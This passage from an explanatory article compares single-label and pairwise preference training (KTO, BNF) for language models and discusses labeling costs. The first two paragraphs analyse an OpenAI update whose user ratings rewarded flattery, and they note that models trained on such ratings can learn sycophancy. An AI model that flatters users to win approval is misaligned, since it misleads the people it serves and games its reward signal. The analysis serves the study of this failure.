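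The episode therefore shows a risk in the labels, though it doesn't test single-sample losses. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings with KTO or BNF could learn to flatter. Reinforcement learning may increase the risk, because the model can produce answers more flattering than any that users have rated. But OpenAI had other reward signals to counter the ratings, while a model trained with KTO on ratings alone would have only the reference model to counter them.

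Pairs would not necessarily have prevented the problem. Before releasing an update, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users, looking at side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those tests suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

### What labels cost

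Several papers argue that single labels are cheaper than pairs, but few give prices. Ethayarajh and colleagues say binary feedback is cheaper and faster to collect but give no figures for either claim. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2026) described ELBO-KTO as "far cheaper" when they presented it at a workshop, also without figures. Lee and colleagues, citing earlier papers, say an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs up to 10 to 30 dollars, but they give no matching price for a single label.

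In the code experiment, preparing the automatically labeled data for the 3B model took about 78 GPU-hours. Sampling eight programs for each of the 5,018 problems took 11 of those hours, or about one GPU-second per program. The other 67 went to the finer labels, which required dividing the reference solutions into functions and writing tests for each function. The researchers could reuse the divided solutions and tests for other models. The tests ran on ordinary processors, and the paper does not say how long they took.

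Single labels may save little money when raters are paid. Comparing two answers takes about as much reading as labeling them separately, and one comparison can also be split into two labels. Single labels are much cheaper mainly when users supply them for free or software can check the answers.
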